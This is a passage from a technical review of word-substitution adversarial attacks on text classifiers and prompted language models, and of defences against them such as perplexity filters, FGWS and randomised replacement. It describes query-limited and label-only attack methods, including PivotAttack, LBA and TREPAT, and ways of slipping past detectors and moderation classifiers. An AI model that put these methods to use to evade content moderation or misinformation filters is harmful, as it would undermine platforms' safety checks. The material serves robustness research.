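The detector would catch crude or heavy attacks but miss most texts in which only a few words were replaced with synonyms. False alarms are a greater problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts have had 5% of their words replaced with synonyms. The detector would flag 21 of these and 495 clean texts, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. To stay below the threshold, an attacker can also filter candidate replacements with a language model, as Alzantot and colleagues did.

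These estimates are optimistic because all the passages came from Wikipedia. A real system also receives lists, recipes and slang. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, an answer to an ordinary question had a perplexity of 166, and some valid answers containing code or equations had abnormally high perplexity. A threshold strict enough to catch a light attack would flag these answers too.

Some attacks don't produce odd text. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants false documents in a database from which a language model retrieves information. Each document consists of the target question and a passage written by GPT-4, so it reads normally. A perplexity filter could not catch these documents without also flagging a large share of the clean ones. However, *PoisonedRAG* reports calculating perplexity with cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer and gives no probabilities, so the details of the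 test are unclear.

A detector could instead look for a sudden jump in perplexity within a text, which a long passage would not dilute. *Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) tried to locate a single randomly substituted word in each sentence by finding the short sequence of words with the highest perplexity. This identified the right position in 18.6% of 8,188 sentences, compared with 2.0% for guessing. The method can miss the swap because ordinary sentences also contain surprising words, such as names, and because a swap can make the unchanged words next to it improbable.

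## Why rare words are a weak point, and how far

A swap raises perplexity most when the new word is improbable, and improbable words are often rare. Many researchers think that rare words also make classifiers easier to fool. Their case combines three claims:

1. Attacks replace words with rarer ones.
2. Models learn rare words less well than common ones.
3. The rarity of the new words is what changes the prediction.

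There is good evidence that most attacks insert rarer words and that models learn such words less well, but the evidence that rarity itself changes predictions is much weaker.

### Three senses of "rare"

A word can be rare in the text from which a model first learned language (its pretraining text), in the labelled texts from which a classifier learned its task, or as a token. For a BERT classifier of news items, the three can come apart:

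| | In pretraining text | In labelled news items | As a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "market" | Common | Common | One common token |
| "banana" | Fairly common | Presumably rare | Probably one token |
| "polychora" | Very rare | Presumably absent | Several pieces, each more common than the word |
| [MASK] | Very common | Absent | One common token |

"Banana" is an ordinary English word, so BERT's pretraining text includes it in many contexts. But if hardly any of the labelled news items used for fine-tuning mention bananas, the classifier has little evidence of which class the word indicates.

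How a rare word got into the text also matters. If a reviewer calls a film "lugubrious", the word usually fits the rest of the review and is evidence of the reviewer's opinion. If an attack replaces "dull" with the same word, the classifier loses the evidence in "dull" and also has to process an unfamiliar word, so a changed prediction could be due to either.

### The words that attacks insert

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often the words in four synonym attacks occur in the classifier's labelled training texts (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020). Two of these, PWWS and the genetic algorithm, are published attacks. The other two are baselines that pick positions at random and take synonyms from WordNet. One baseline also picks the synonym at random, while the other picks the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence.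 The table gives the average natural logarithm of the counts for attacks on RoBERTa with long film reviews. RoBERTa classified 93.4% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

| Attack | Replaced words | New words | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

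A fall from 6.9 to 4.4 means that PWWS typically replaced a word that occurs about 990 times in the training texts with one that occurs about 80 times. Part of the fall comes from replacement words that don't occur in the training texts. Without them, the PWWS average falls only to 5.0. These absent words account for more of the fall on SST-2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews, where the PWWS average fell from 4.8 to 2.9 with them and only to 4.0 without them.

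Replacing words with random synonyms lowers word frequency from about 2,000 occurrences to about 30, a larger fall than with PWWS. This is probably because most words in running text are common, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is. An attack that draws on a list of synonyms will therefore insert rarer words even if its search doesn't favor them.

The two baselines differ only in how they pick the synonym, so comparing them can show whether the search tends to pick rare words. If rare words were especially good at fooling RoBERTa, the most damaging synonyms should be rarer than random ones. They were slightly more common on long reviews (3.6 against 3.4) and equally common on SST-2 (2.1 in both cases). Yet they cut accuracy to 41.5%, while the random synonyms left it at 87.3%. Rarity therefore can't explain most of the damage, unless the random baseline also changed far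 fewer words. The averages could still hide a few very rare words that caused much of the damage.

People use rare words much less than attack algorithms do. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, reanalysed film reviews that crowd workers had altered to fool a RoBERTa classifier, keeping only those whose sentiment had stayed the same. The workers' replacements were on average 1.8 times rarer than the original words, compared with 4.5 times for the genetic algorithm, 7 times for BAE and 12 times for TextFooler.

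The size of the drop in word frequency had no significant effect on whether an attack succeeded. For BAE, the average difference in log frequency was 1.9 in successful attacks and 2.0 in failed ones, and for the crowd workers it was 0.5 and 0.6. The workers' choice of which words to replace did matter, since success had a correlation of 0.26 with the average importance of those words, as measured by deletion.

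### How training treats rare words

Most language models store one vector for each token, which starts out random. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, point out that a token's input vector receives no gradient unless the token occurs in the current batch of text. With the simplest training rule, the final vector of token $w$ is

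$$e_w^{\text{final}} = e_w^{\text{start}} - \sum_{t\,:\,w \in B_t} \eta_t \frac{\partial J_t}{\partial e_w}$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the step size and $J_t$ the loss. A rare token has few terms in the sum, so more of the random start can survive. BERT and GPT-2 use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. In such models, each prediction also nudges the vectors of absent tokens to make them less likely, but this teaches the model nothing about what they mean.

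Papadimitriou and Prince looked for traces of the random start in two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, whose developers had released copies from many stages of training. They split the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups by frequency. Within each group, they measured the distances between the words' vectors at the start of training and again at the end, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was zero only for the 100 most common words, so the less frequent groups kept some of their random arrangement to the end.

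The 1,000th most frequent word in English is still common, so this experiment didn't test words such as "odoriferous". The same reasoning suggests that the vectors of such rare words would keep more of their random start. But the vectors of rarer words also changed more with each occurrence, which partly makes up for the words occurring less often. And a trace of the random start isn't necessarily harmful, since a vector with thousands of coordinates can contain some noise and still be useful.

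Rare words also tend to take up more tokens. White and Arase, in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, replaced the content words of test sentences with rarer ones, which made the sentences longer in tokens. Splitting a rare word into pieces can help because the pieces occur in many other words and have well-trained vectors. But the model has to work out the word's meaning from those pieces, which is easier for "unwatchable" than for "lugubrious".

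### Under-trained tokens

The extreme case is a token in the vocabulary that hardly ever occurs in the training text. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes such "glitch tokens" as entries that cause erratic or incoherent output, and attributes them to appearing too rarely in pretraining text.

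One way to find undertrained tokens is to add dummy tokens to the vocabulary that never occur in the training text. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, averages the trained vectors of such dummies and lists the real tokens whose vectors lie closest to the average. The model has probably learned little more about these real tokens than about the dummies. The number of such tokens depends on the tokenizer. *MUTANT* compares two tokenizers that share 90% of their vocabulary and finds far fewer of them when the last 10% consists of multi-word units than when it consists of more word pieces.

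Attackers may be able to exploit such tokens, but the evidence is indirect. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used a gradient-guided search to find gibberish strings that make a model produce the same kind of continuation as an ordinary prompt. For the two models whose training text they had, the gibberish contained rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts. They suggested that under-trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal, but did not test this.

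The list of candidates could also explain this result. Most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that can choose any entry will insert many rare tokens even if nothing in the search favors them. Melamed and colleagues report how evenly the prompts used their tokens, on a scale where 1 means every token is equally frequent. For Pythia 1.4B, the gibberish scored 0.93 and the ordinary prompts 0.80, so the gibberish was closer to a random draw from a vocabulary.

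"Banana" is presumably a well-trained token in every large model, so none of this applies to it. Synonym attacks probably insert few glitch tokens, because they choose replacements from dictionaries and lists of neighbouring words.

### LongTail-Swap

Testing whether models understand rare words less well requires knowing how often each word occurred in their training text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) used models trained on small public collections of 10 million or 100 million words, in which every word could be counted. It tested eight designs, each trained once on each collection.

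For each test, a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote two sentences, one for each of two equally rare words. The two words were then swapped. With common words, for example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". The model under test passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones. Because each word appears in both a correct and an incorrect sentence, a model can't pass just by giving the more common word a higher probability.

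A model can't be expected to understand a word if its training text never made the meaning clear. Algayres and colleagues therefore replaced the rare word with an invented one, "blick", and showed Llama one training sentence containing it. They kept the test only if Llama could then identify where "blick" belonged.

Two other tests use the same method for grammar. One swaps different forms of a word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and the other breaks agreement, as in "this renunciations". The table shows how far average accuracy fell from the most frequent words (more than 512 occurrences) to the rarest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

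| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Word forms | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

Word rarity hurt the models' understanding of meaning most and their handling of grammatical agreement least. For the models trained on 100 million words, performance on agreement had no statistically significant relation to word frequency. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a tokenizer that splits off the plural "-s" lets a model detect an agreement error without knowing the noun.

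The models did better than chance even on words that occurred only once in training. Models trained on the larger collection also did better on rare words that had occurred equally often in both collections, probably because they knew the surrounding words better and so learned more from each occurrence. Modern models train on trillions of words, so a word may need to be much rarer to be as difficult for them, but we can't tell from this study how much rarer.

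Context can also make up for missing knowledge. When Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, accuracy on meaning rose by about 5 points for words that occurred fewer than eight times. An attack, by contrast, puts a rare word into a text that wasn't written to explain it.

### Why rarity alone need not change an answer

Even if a model knows little about a word, that word need not change its answer. A very simple classifier, which treats the words of a text as independent, shows why. Replacing word $w$ with $w'$ changes its log odds between "negative" and "positive" by

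$$\ln \frac{p(w' \mid \text{neg})}{p(w' \mid \text{pos})} - \ln \frac{p(w \mid \text{neg})}{p(w \mid \text{pos})}$$

Suppose "dull" is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "banana" is equally rare in both. The first term is then zero, however rare "banana" is. Replacing "dull" with "banana" removes the evidence in "dull", which divides the odds of "negative" by four, but it adds no evidence for "positive". A common neutral word would have the same effect.

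The classifier has to estimate these ratios from its training texts, and the estimates are poor for rare words. If a neutral word occurs four times and the two labels are equally common, all four occurrences fall under the same label 12.5% of the time. The classifier may then treat the word as strong evidence for that label. A neutral word that occurs 100 times almost never falls under only one label. An attacker who can try many rare words will find some of these accidental associations.

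BERT processes each word in the context of the others, so an unfamiliar word can disturb how it processes the rest of the text. That may be why the tutorial's classifier was so confident in its label for the altered Exxon headline, when losing the evidence in the replaced words would by itself have left it unsure. But the headline also repeated the same word four times, which could also have affected the result.

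### Replacing rare words with common ones

If rare words cause the errors, replacing them with common ones should correct many of them. Mozes and colleagues built a detector on this idea, called frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). It works in four steps:

1. FGWS picks out every word whose log frequency $\phi$ in the training texts is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. For each such word $x$, it collects a set $S(x)$ of WordNet synonyms and nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors.
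3. It replaces $x$ with the most frequent member of that set, $x' = \arg\max_{w \in S(x)} \phi(w)$, provided that $x'$ is more frequent than $x$.
4. It runs the classifier on the original text $X$ and the new text $X'$. If the original answer was $y$, FGWS flags the text as an attack when $f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$, where $f(X)_y$ is the probability of $y$.

Mozes and colleagues chose $\delta$ by trying several values on attacked texts, and set $\gamma$ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a validation set.

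In one example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", which changed the classification to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, which restored the original classification and its 99.9% confidence.

The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on all the attacked texts, before and after FGWS replaced the rare words.

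| Attack | Long reviews: before | Long reviews: after | SST-2: before | SST-2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 87.3% | 91.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Most damaging synonym | 41.5% | 85.9% | 68.9% | 84.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 47.7% | 80.6% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 57.4% | 78.2% |

On unaltered texts, the same replacements lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points for long reviews and 1.8 points for SST-2. As a detector, FGWS caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks on long reviews and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered texts. If one text in 100 were an attack, about 8% of the texts it flagged would be attacks.

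The restored accuracy is evidence that rare words are a useful sign of these attacks, but it is weaker evidence that their rarity caused the errors. When FGWS replaced "odoriferous" with the more common "sweet", it also restored the original meaning. An "impertinent, odoriferous" comedy sounds unappealing to a human reader too. Attacked texts also often lie just past the point where the label changes, so many other changes would restore the correct answer.

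Mozes and colleagues compare FGWS with a simpler method, which replaces only words absent from the training texts, each with a randomly chosen related word. When PWWS attacked a convolutional network, the simpler method raised accuracy on long reviews from 10.2% to 27.4%, while FGWS raised it to 70.2%. But FGWS also replaces rare words that occur in the training texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing common replacements.

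A better test would prevent attacks from using rarer words. Mozes and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment by requiring each new word to be as frequent as the one it replaced. The attacks became much weaker, but the rule also left them with fewer candidates, which weakens any attack. A fair test would compare an attack limited to, say, five equally frequent synonyms per word with one limited to five synonyms drawn at random from the full list. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

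FGWS would probably do little against "banana". It would look for a more common neighbour, such as "fruit", which gives the classifier no more evidence about pensions than "banana" does. In a collection of news items, the most common neighbour may even be "apple", because of the computer company, and substituting it could add false evidence for Sci/tech.

### Common words that fool a classifier

Hauser and colleagues also counted how often the original and new words occurred in the training texts of their BERT classifiers. The table gives the medians, along with the success rates of the four attacks.

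| Attack | AG News: original → new | AG News: success | Yelp: original → new | Yelp: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 → 18 | 85.0% | 4,240 → 19 | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 889 → 24 | 65.0% | 5,715 → 13 | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 585 → 344 | 79.4% | 4,521 → 3,398 | 93.5% |
| BAE | 617 → 4 | 14.3% | 4,601 → 44 | 31.5% |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on Yelp, although its new words were nearly as common as the originals. On AG News, BAE used the rarest words and had the lowest success rate. Rare words are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed. The four attacks have different constraints, so the table can't isolate the effect of rarity. Hauser and colleagues think BERT-Attack's loose limits let it choose more effective words, while attacks that must stay closer to the original meaning have to rely on words unfamiliar to the model.

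This weakens detectors that depend on word frequency, such as FGWS. Since BERT-Attack's replacement words are mostly common, FGWS would leave many of them in place. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) points out that FGWS builds on an observation about only two attack methods. Researchers still use FGWS for comparison, for example in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

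Hauser and colleagues also found that the attacks often replace words typical of the correct class with words typical of another, which could explain why the attacks succeed. They counted a word as most typical of the class in which it made up the largest share of all words. If "quiet" is most typical of positive reviews, for example, putting it into a negative review adds evidence for the wrong label. On Yelp, 73% to 76% of the original words were most typical of the correct class. Among the replacement words, the figure was 45% for TextFooler, 42% for BAE, 36% for BERT-Attack and 34% for PWWS.

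With two labels, about half of a random set of words would be most typical of the correct class, so these attacks favoured words typical of the opposite class. The result for BERT-Attack is the most reliable, because a word that occurs 3,398 times is clearly associated with its class, whereas the most typical class of a word that occurs 13 times may be due to chance.

The AG News figures are harder to interpret. AG News has four classes of equal size, so a random set of words would score about 25%. TextFooler's share fell from 67% to 25%, so it removed words typical of the correct class, but there is little sign that its replacements were skewed towards the other classes. The shares for BERT-Attack (23%) and PWWS (16%) are lower. BAE's is only 9%, but many of its words occur so rarely that their most typical class is uninformative.

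A version of the "banana" attack could separate these explanations. A researcher would choose positions in each news item and fill them with "banana", then with a word that is common in news of every class, perhaps "Tuesday", and finally with "polychora". All three versions remove the same evidence. If "banana" changed the label more often than "Tuesday", rarity in the labelled texts would be a likely cause. If "polychora" changed it even more often, rarity in pretraining text would probably matter too. The test should use many words of each kind, because a single word could happen to be associated with one class.

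### Random replacements that favour common words

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) combined the idea behind FGWS with randomness. The defence selects every rare word in a text, then adds other words at random until it has 30% of the total, leaving out stop words. For each selected word, it finds the 20 nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, keeps the ten most frequent and picks one at random.

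Replacing so many words lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. Bao and colleagues therefore gave BERT a second output that estimates whether a text has been attacked, and replaced words only in texts flagged as suspicious. They also trained BERT on attacked texts and on randomised copies. The table shows the results as they added each part, using short film reviews attacked with TextFooler.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
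|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% |
| Training on attacked texts | 85.6% | 34.6% |
| With random replacements as well | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| With replacements only in suspicious texts | 86.6% | 66.0% |

The replacements raised accuracy under attack by 38 points, and randomness probably accounts for part of this gain. The defended classifier randomly alters each text an attacker submits before classifying it, so the effect of a single swap is hard to measure and the search may pick the wrong words. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

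Bao and colleagues tested whether word frequency matters by running the defence with and without its bias towards common words. Without the bias, random replacements still raised accuracy under attack. With it, accuracy was higher on both attacked and ordinary texts. This comparison is fairer than the one between FGWS and its simpler alternative, because both versions replace the same share of words. It supports the view that rare words cause some of the damage. But replacing rare words first also replaces more of the attacker's words, which would help even if their rarity were harmless.

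### Grammar with rare words

Researchers can also measure the harm by filling sentences with rare words without trying to fool the model. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) does this with BLiMP, a standard test of English grammar made of paired sentences. One sentence in each pair is acceptable, and the other contains an error, as in "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

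White and Arase generated new sentences for all 67 types of contrast in BLiMP, with 1,000 pairs per type in each of three frequency bands, or 67,000 pairs per band. They drew the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these bands and left names and function words alone. Common words had Zipf frequencies between 3.5 and 5.5, and "banana" would probably be among them. Rare words scored between 2.4 and 3.2. Very rare words scored between 1.2 and 2.2, which is about 16 to 160 uses per billion words. A typical pair from the rarer bands contrasts "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" with the ungrammatical "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

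Rarer words made the sentences steadily less probable in every model. From the most to the least frequent words, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less probable. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare | Change in points, common to very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
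| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

The losses ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 points, and larger models were not consistently more robust. The losses are small partly because the test compares two sentences with mostly the same words. A rare word lowers the probability of both, so most of its effect cancels out. Similarly, a word that is equally rare under both labels doesn't change the answer of the simple classifier above.

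Accuracy falls by more than the average where the correct choice depends on knowing the particular word. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of "yes". For one type of passive sentence, average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.3% with very rare ones. In one passive example, the model has to prefer "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced", which requires knowing that people don't normally flounce something. Accuracy also fell by 8.5 points when a pronoun had to match the gender of a rare noun.

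Accuracy on subject-verb agreement held up well, because word endings are enough to judge it. It even rose by 5 points in sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. White and Arase suggest that familiar combinations of common words can mislead a model, and that it relies more on the endings when the words are rare.

Some of the losses come from flawed or obscure test sentences. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 types of contrast. For the types where the models did worse with rare words, the speakers also became less accurate, falling from 97.7% to 87.7%, and answered "cannot decide" twice as often. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended, the models' loss on these types shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

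Their earlier version of the test, from March 2026, suggests that awkward combinations of words can do more harm than rarity. That version swapped words in the original BLiMP sentences instead of generating new sentences. Replacing the words with other common words lowered the accuracy of four models by 6.5 to 7.2 points, and using very rare words instead lowered it by only another 0.4 to 2.2 points. The September version controls more carefully for which words can go together, and its median accuracy gap between the original sentences and new ones with common words was only 1.6 points.

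*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also found no special treatment of rare words inside language models, in a task that doesn't depend on meaning. Five Pythia models had to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. For each of four token-frequency bands, the researchers searched for the smallest set of internal connections that could do the task. The sets differed between bands and were larger for rare tokens, but connections found with one band also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the full sets' performance.

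These experiments don't rule out a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *FreqBLiMP* averages results over thousands of rare words, but an attacker needs only one that works. The models it tested also weren't trained on labelled examples, so it can't show what happens when a word is common in pretraining text but absent from a classifier's training data, as "banana" may be.

### Rare words already in the text

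Rare words can also affect a model when the original writer chose them. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that language models do better at tasks such as mathematics and translation when a prompt uses more frequent expressions. It offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, frequent paraphrases have a lower negative log-likelihood, but it describes the link between lower negative log-likelihood and more accurate answers as a hypothesis. A paraphrase can also make a problem clearer in ways unrelated to frequency.

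Models rely more on context to interpret rare words than common ones. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests this by giving models a definition that conflicts with a word's usual meaning and asking them to translate a sentence containing it. Five models, including GPT-5.5, followed the new definition for 70.9% of common words, 75.3% of moderately common ones and 79.0% of rare ones. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and the models usually accepted the new definition even for common words.

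This may limit the damage that a single rare word can do. If a model has learned little about the word "odoriferous", the rest of the review should have more influence on how it interprets the word, and it should still classify a review with plenty of other praise as positive. A synonym attack overcomes this by replacing more words until little of that praise is left.

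## Word swaps against large language models

A classifier built on BERT returns a probability for every label, but a large language model returns text, which an attacker has to convert into something a goal function can score. How hard this is depends on how the developer uses the model.

One option is to fine-tune the model. The developer replaces its last layer with one that scores the labels and trains it on labelled examples, as with BERT, and the attacks described so far then work unchanged. The other option is to write an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and put the review after it. If the attacker can read the model's next-token probabilities, a score is still available. Let $v_y$ be the word that stands for label $y$ and $c(x)$ the whole prompt containing review $x$. Then

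$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(v_y \mid c(x))}{\sum_{y'} p(v_{y'} \mid c(x))}$$

Many commercial services charge for each query and hide these probabilities, so the attacker sees only a word or a sentence and has to decide which label it matches.

The answer may also vary from one query to the next, because language models usually pick tokens at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. If a model gives "negative" 60% and "positive" 40% before this adjustment, it answers "positive" 1.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Someone who submits the same unaltered review 50 times then has a 58% chance of getting "positive" at least once. A search that stops at the first changed answer may therefore succeed by luck, so a careful attacker would repeat the final query.

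An attacker who controls the whole prompt can swap words in the instruction as well as the review, while someone who posts reviews on a website can usually change only the review. If a swap in the instruction leaves the task the same, as changing "review" to "critique" does, a different answer would be an error. But changing "negative" to "banana" removes one of the permitted answers, so a different answer wouldn't show that the model had made a mistake.

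### Searching with only a label

Greedy search relies on small changes in the classifier's probabilities to choose each swap. In the "banana" attack on the news item about pensions, the classifier still labelled the item Business after five swaps. If the search had used only labels, the 18 candidates in the first round would almost certainly have tied, and it would have had to choose among them at random.

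Most label-only attacks avoid this problem by first replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text badly. They then restore original words wherever the label stays wrong, and look for closer synonyms for the words that remain changed. The attacker learns from each query in these later steps whether a milder version of the text still fools the model.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. They look for a small set of words $S$ that holds the prediction in place. To test a set, they keep its words, randomly replace others with [UNK], and record how often the label $f$ stays the same:

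$$p_S = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid S)}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x) = f(z))\big]$$

Averaging the yes-or-no answers over many damaged copies $z$ gives a graded score that a greedy search can use. The search adds whichever word raises $p_S$ most and stops when $p_S$ passes a threshold. In a film review that contains the phrase "one great character interaction", it picked "great" and then "character". The attacker then replaces these words with others that have similar word vectors. The attacker uses [UNK] only to find the positions, as in word importance ranking.

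The graded score takes many queries to estimate. If the label survives all of $N$ random maskings, the attacker can conclude only that the true survival rate is at least $\delta^{1/N}$, with an error risk of $\delta$. For 20 maskings and a 5% risk, that bound is 86%. An attacker with 100 queries and a review of 20 words can try only five maskings per word. Liang and colleagues therefore use a bandit algorithm, which devotes most of the queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

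A set of words can be enough to preserve the label without being necessary for it. In the earlier example of a review with "superb" and "moving", keeping "superb" preserves the label, but replacing it doesn't change the label while "moving" remains. PivotAttack can recover by moving on to other high-scoring words if it has queries left. Choosing the set carefully helped only moderately. Against an LSTM, using a random set instead lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

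Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that greedy searches fix one position after another and so miss good combinations. Their attack also starts from a text with random swaps that already fools the model. It then repeatedly proposes a new synonym at a random one of the changed positions. Before spending a query, it compares the proposal $x'$ with the current text $x^*$, using

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x' \mid x^*)}\right), \qquad \pi(x') = A(x')\,Q(x', x)$$

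$A$ is higher for positions where words were often changed when the label was wrong, and $Q$ measures the quality of the text. The factor $g$ depends on how similar each version is to the original. The attack queries the model only if $\alpha$ exceeds a random number, so it occasionally tries an unpromising text, which can get it out of a dead end. In a test on BERT, 28.8% of accepted texts changed the label when $A$ was included, compared with 21.8% without it.

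The method considers only the positions that the initial random swaps changed, so it doesn't search all combinations of positions. The printed formula for $Q$ rewards higher perplexity, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intend. This is probably a misprint, and perplexity has a weight of only 0.10.

### Results on prompted models

Guo and colleagues tested their attack on BERT and three prompted models, using 50 queries for each short film review and 200 for each Yelp review. The label-only attacks they compared all started from the same texts, so they had the same success rate but differed in how many changed words remained in the final texts.

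| Victim | Film reviews: success | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best | Yelp: success | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 12.9% | 27.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o model | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% | 31.4% |

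It is unclear which version of GPT-4o was the last victim model, because the name given for it, with a date of March 2025, belongs to a small OpenAI text-to-speech model.

With 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the film reviews against BERT, although it had access to the model's probabilities, unlike the label-only attacks. TextFooler uses its queries to rank words and test replacements, while the label-only attacks swap words at random until the label changes, which is quick but makes the text worse. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to change a fifth of the words.

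Liang and colleagues limited their attack to 100 queries and much smaller changes. In the tests below, which used 1,000 texts from each dataset, the attack changed an average of 0.6% to 6.4% of the words. The Yahoo texts are questions sorted by topic.

| Victim | Yelp | Amazon | Short film reviews | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 15.5% | 47.5% | 30.6% | 39.7% |
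| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% | 34.9% | 62.2% | 54.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 16.1% | 21.8% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 6.5% | 32.1% | 29.6% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on all five datasets, and harder to fool than BERT on four. Attacks on the prompted version succeeded suspiciously often on Yahoo. Eight attacks fooled it on 83% to 94% of the questions, and PivotAttack changed only 1.1% of the words. The model's original answers were probably narrow choices between overlapping topics. The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of model to attack. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, PivotAttack beat the next best attack by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

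The two studies report very different results for LeapAttack, an older label-only attack. It fooled BERT on 97.1% of Yelp reviews in one study and 6.1% in the other. It had 200 queries in the first and 100 in the second, but the main reason for the gap is probably that it changed 23% of the words in the first and only 2.6% in the second. We can learn little about a model from an attack's success rate without also knowing the share of words changed.

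All these victim models date from 2025 or earlier, and the open ones whose size is known have at most 7 billion parameters. The results can't be generalized to the leading models of late 2026, which may be easier or harder to fool.

### Language models as the attacker's tool

Large language models can also supply the replacements. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) used them to attack classifiers like those social media companies use to moderate content. The four tasks were recognising propaganda, false claims, rumours and extremely partisan news. The classifiers trained on these tasks were a recurrent network, BERT and two Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

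They set a limit of 50 queries because they estimate that social networks let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. This limit rules out the usual method of ranking words by deletion for long texts, since it would use up all 50 queries within the first paragraph or two of a news article. They added a version of BERT-Attack, one of the attacks in their comparison, that ranks words randomly.

Their own attack, TREPAT, works in four steps:

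1. It splits the text into fragments, usually sentences or long phrases.
2. A language model rewrites each fragment, for instance more simply or more formally.
3. An algorithm compares each rewrite with the original and breaks it into separate changes.
4. A beam search of width 5 applies the changes in different combinations, guided by the victim's probabilities, until the label changes.

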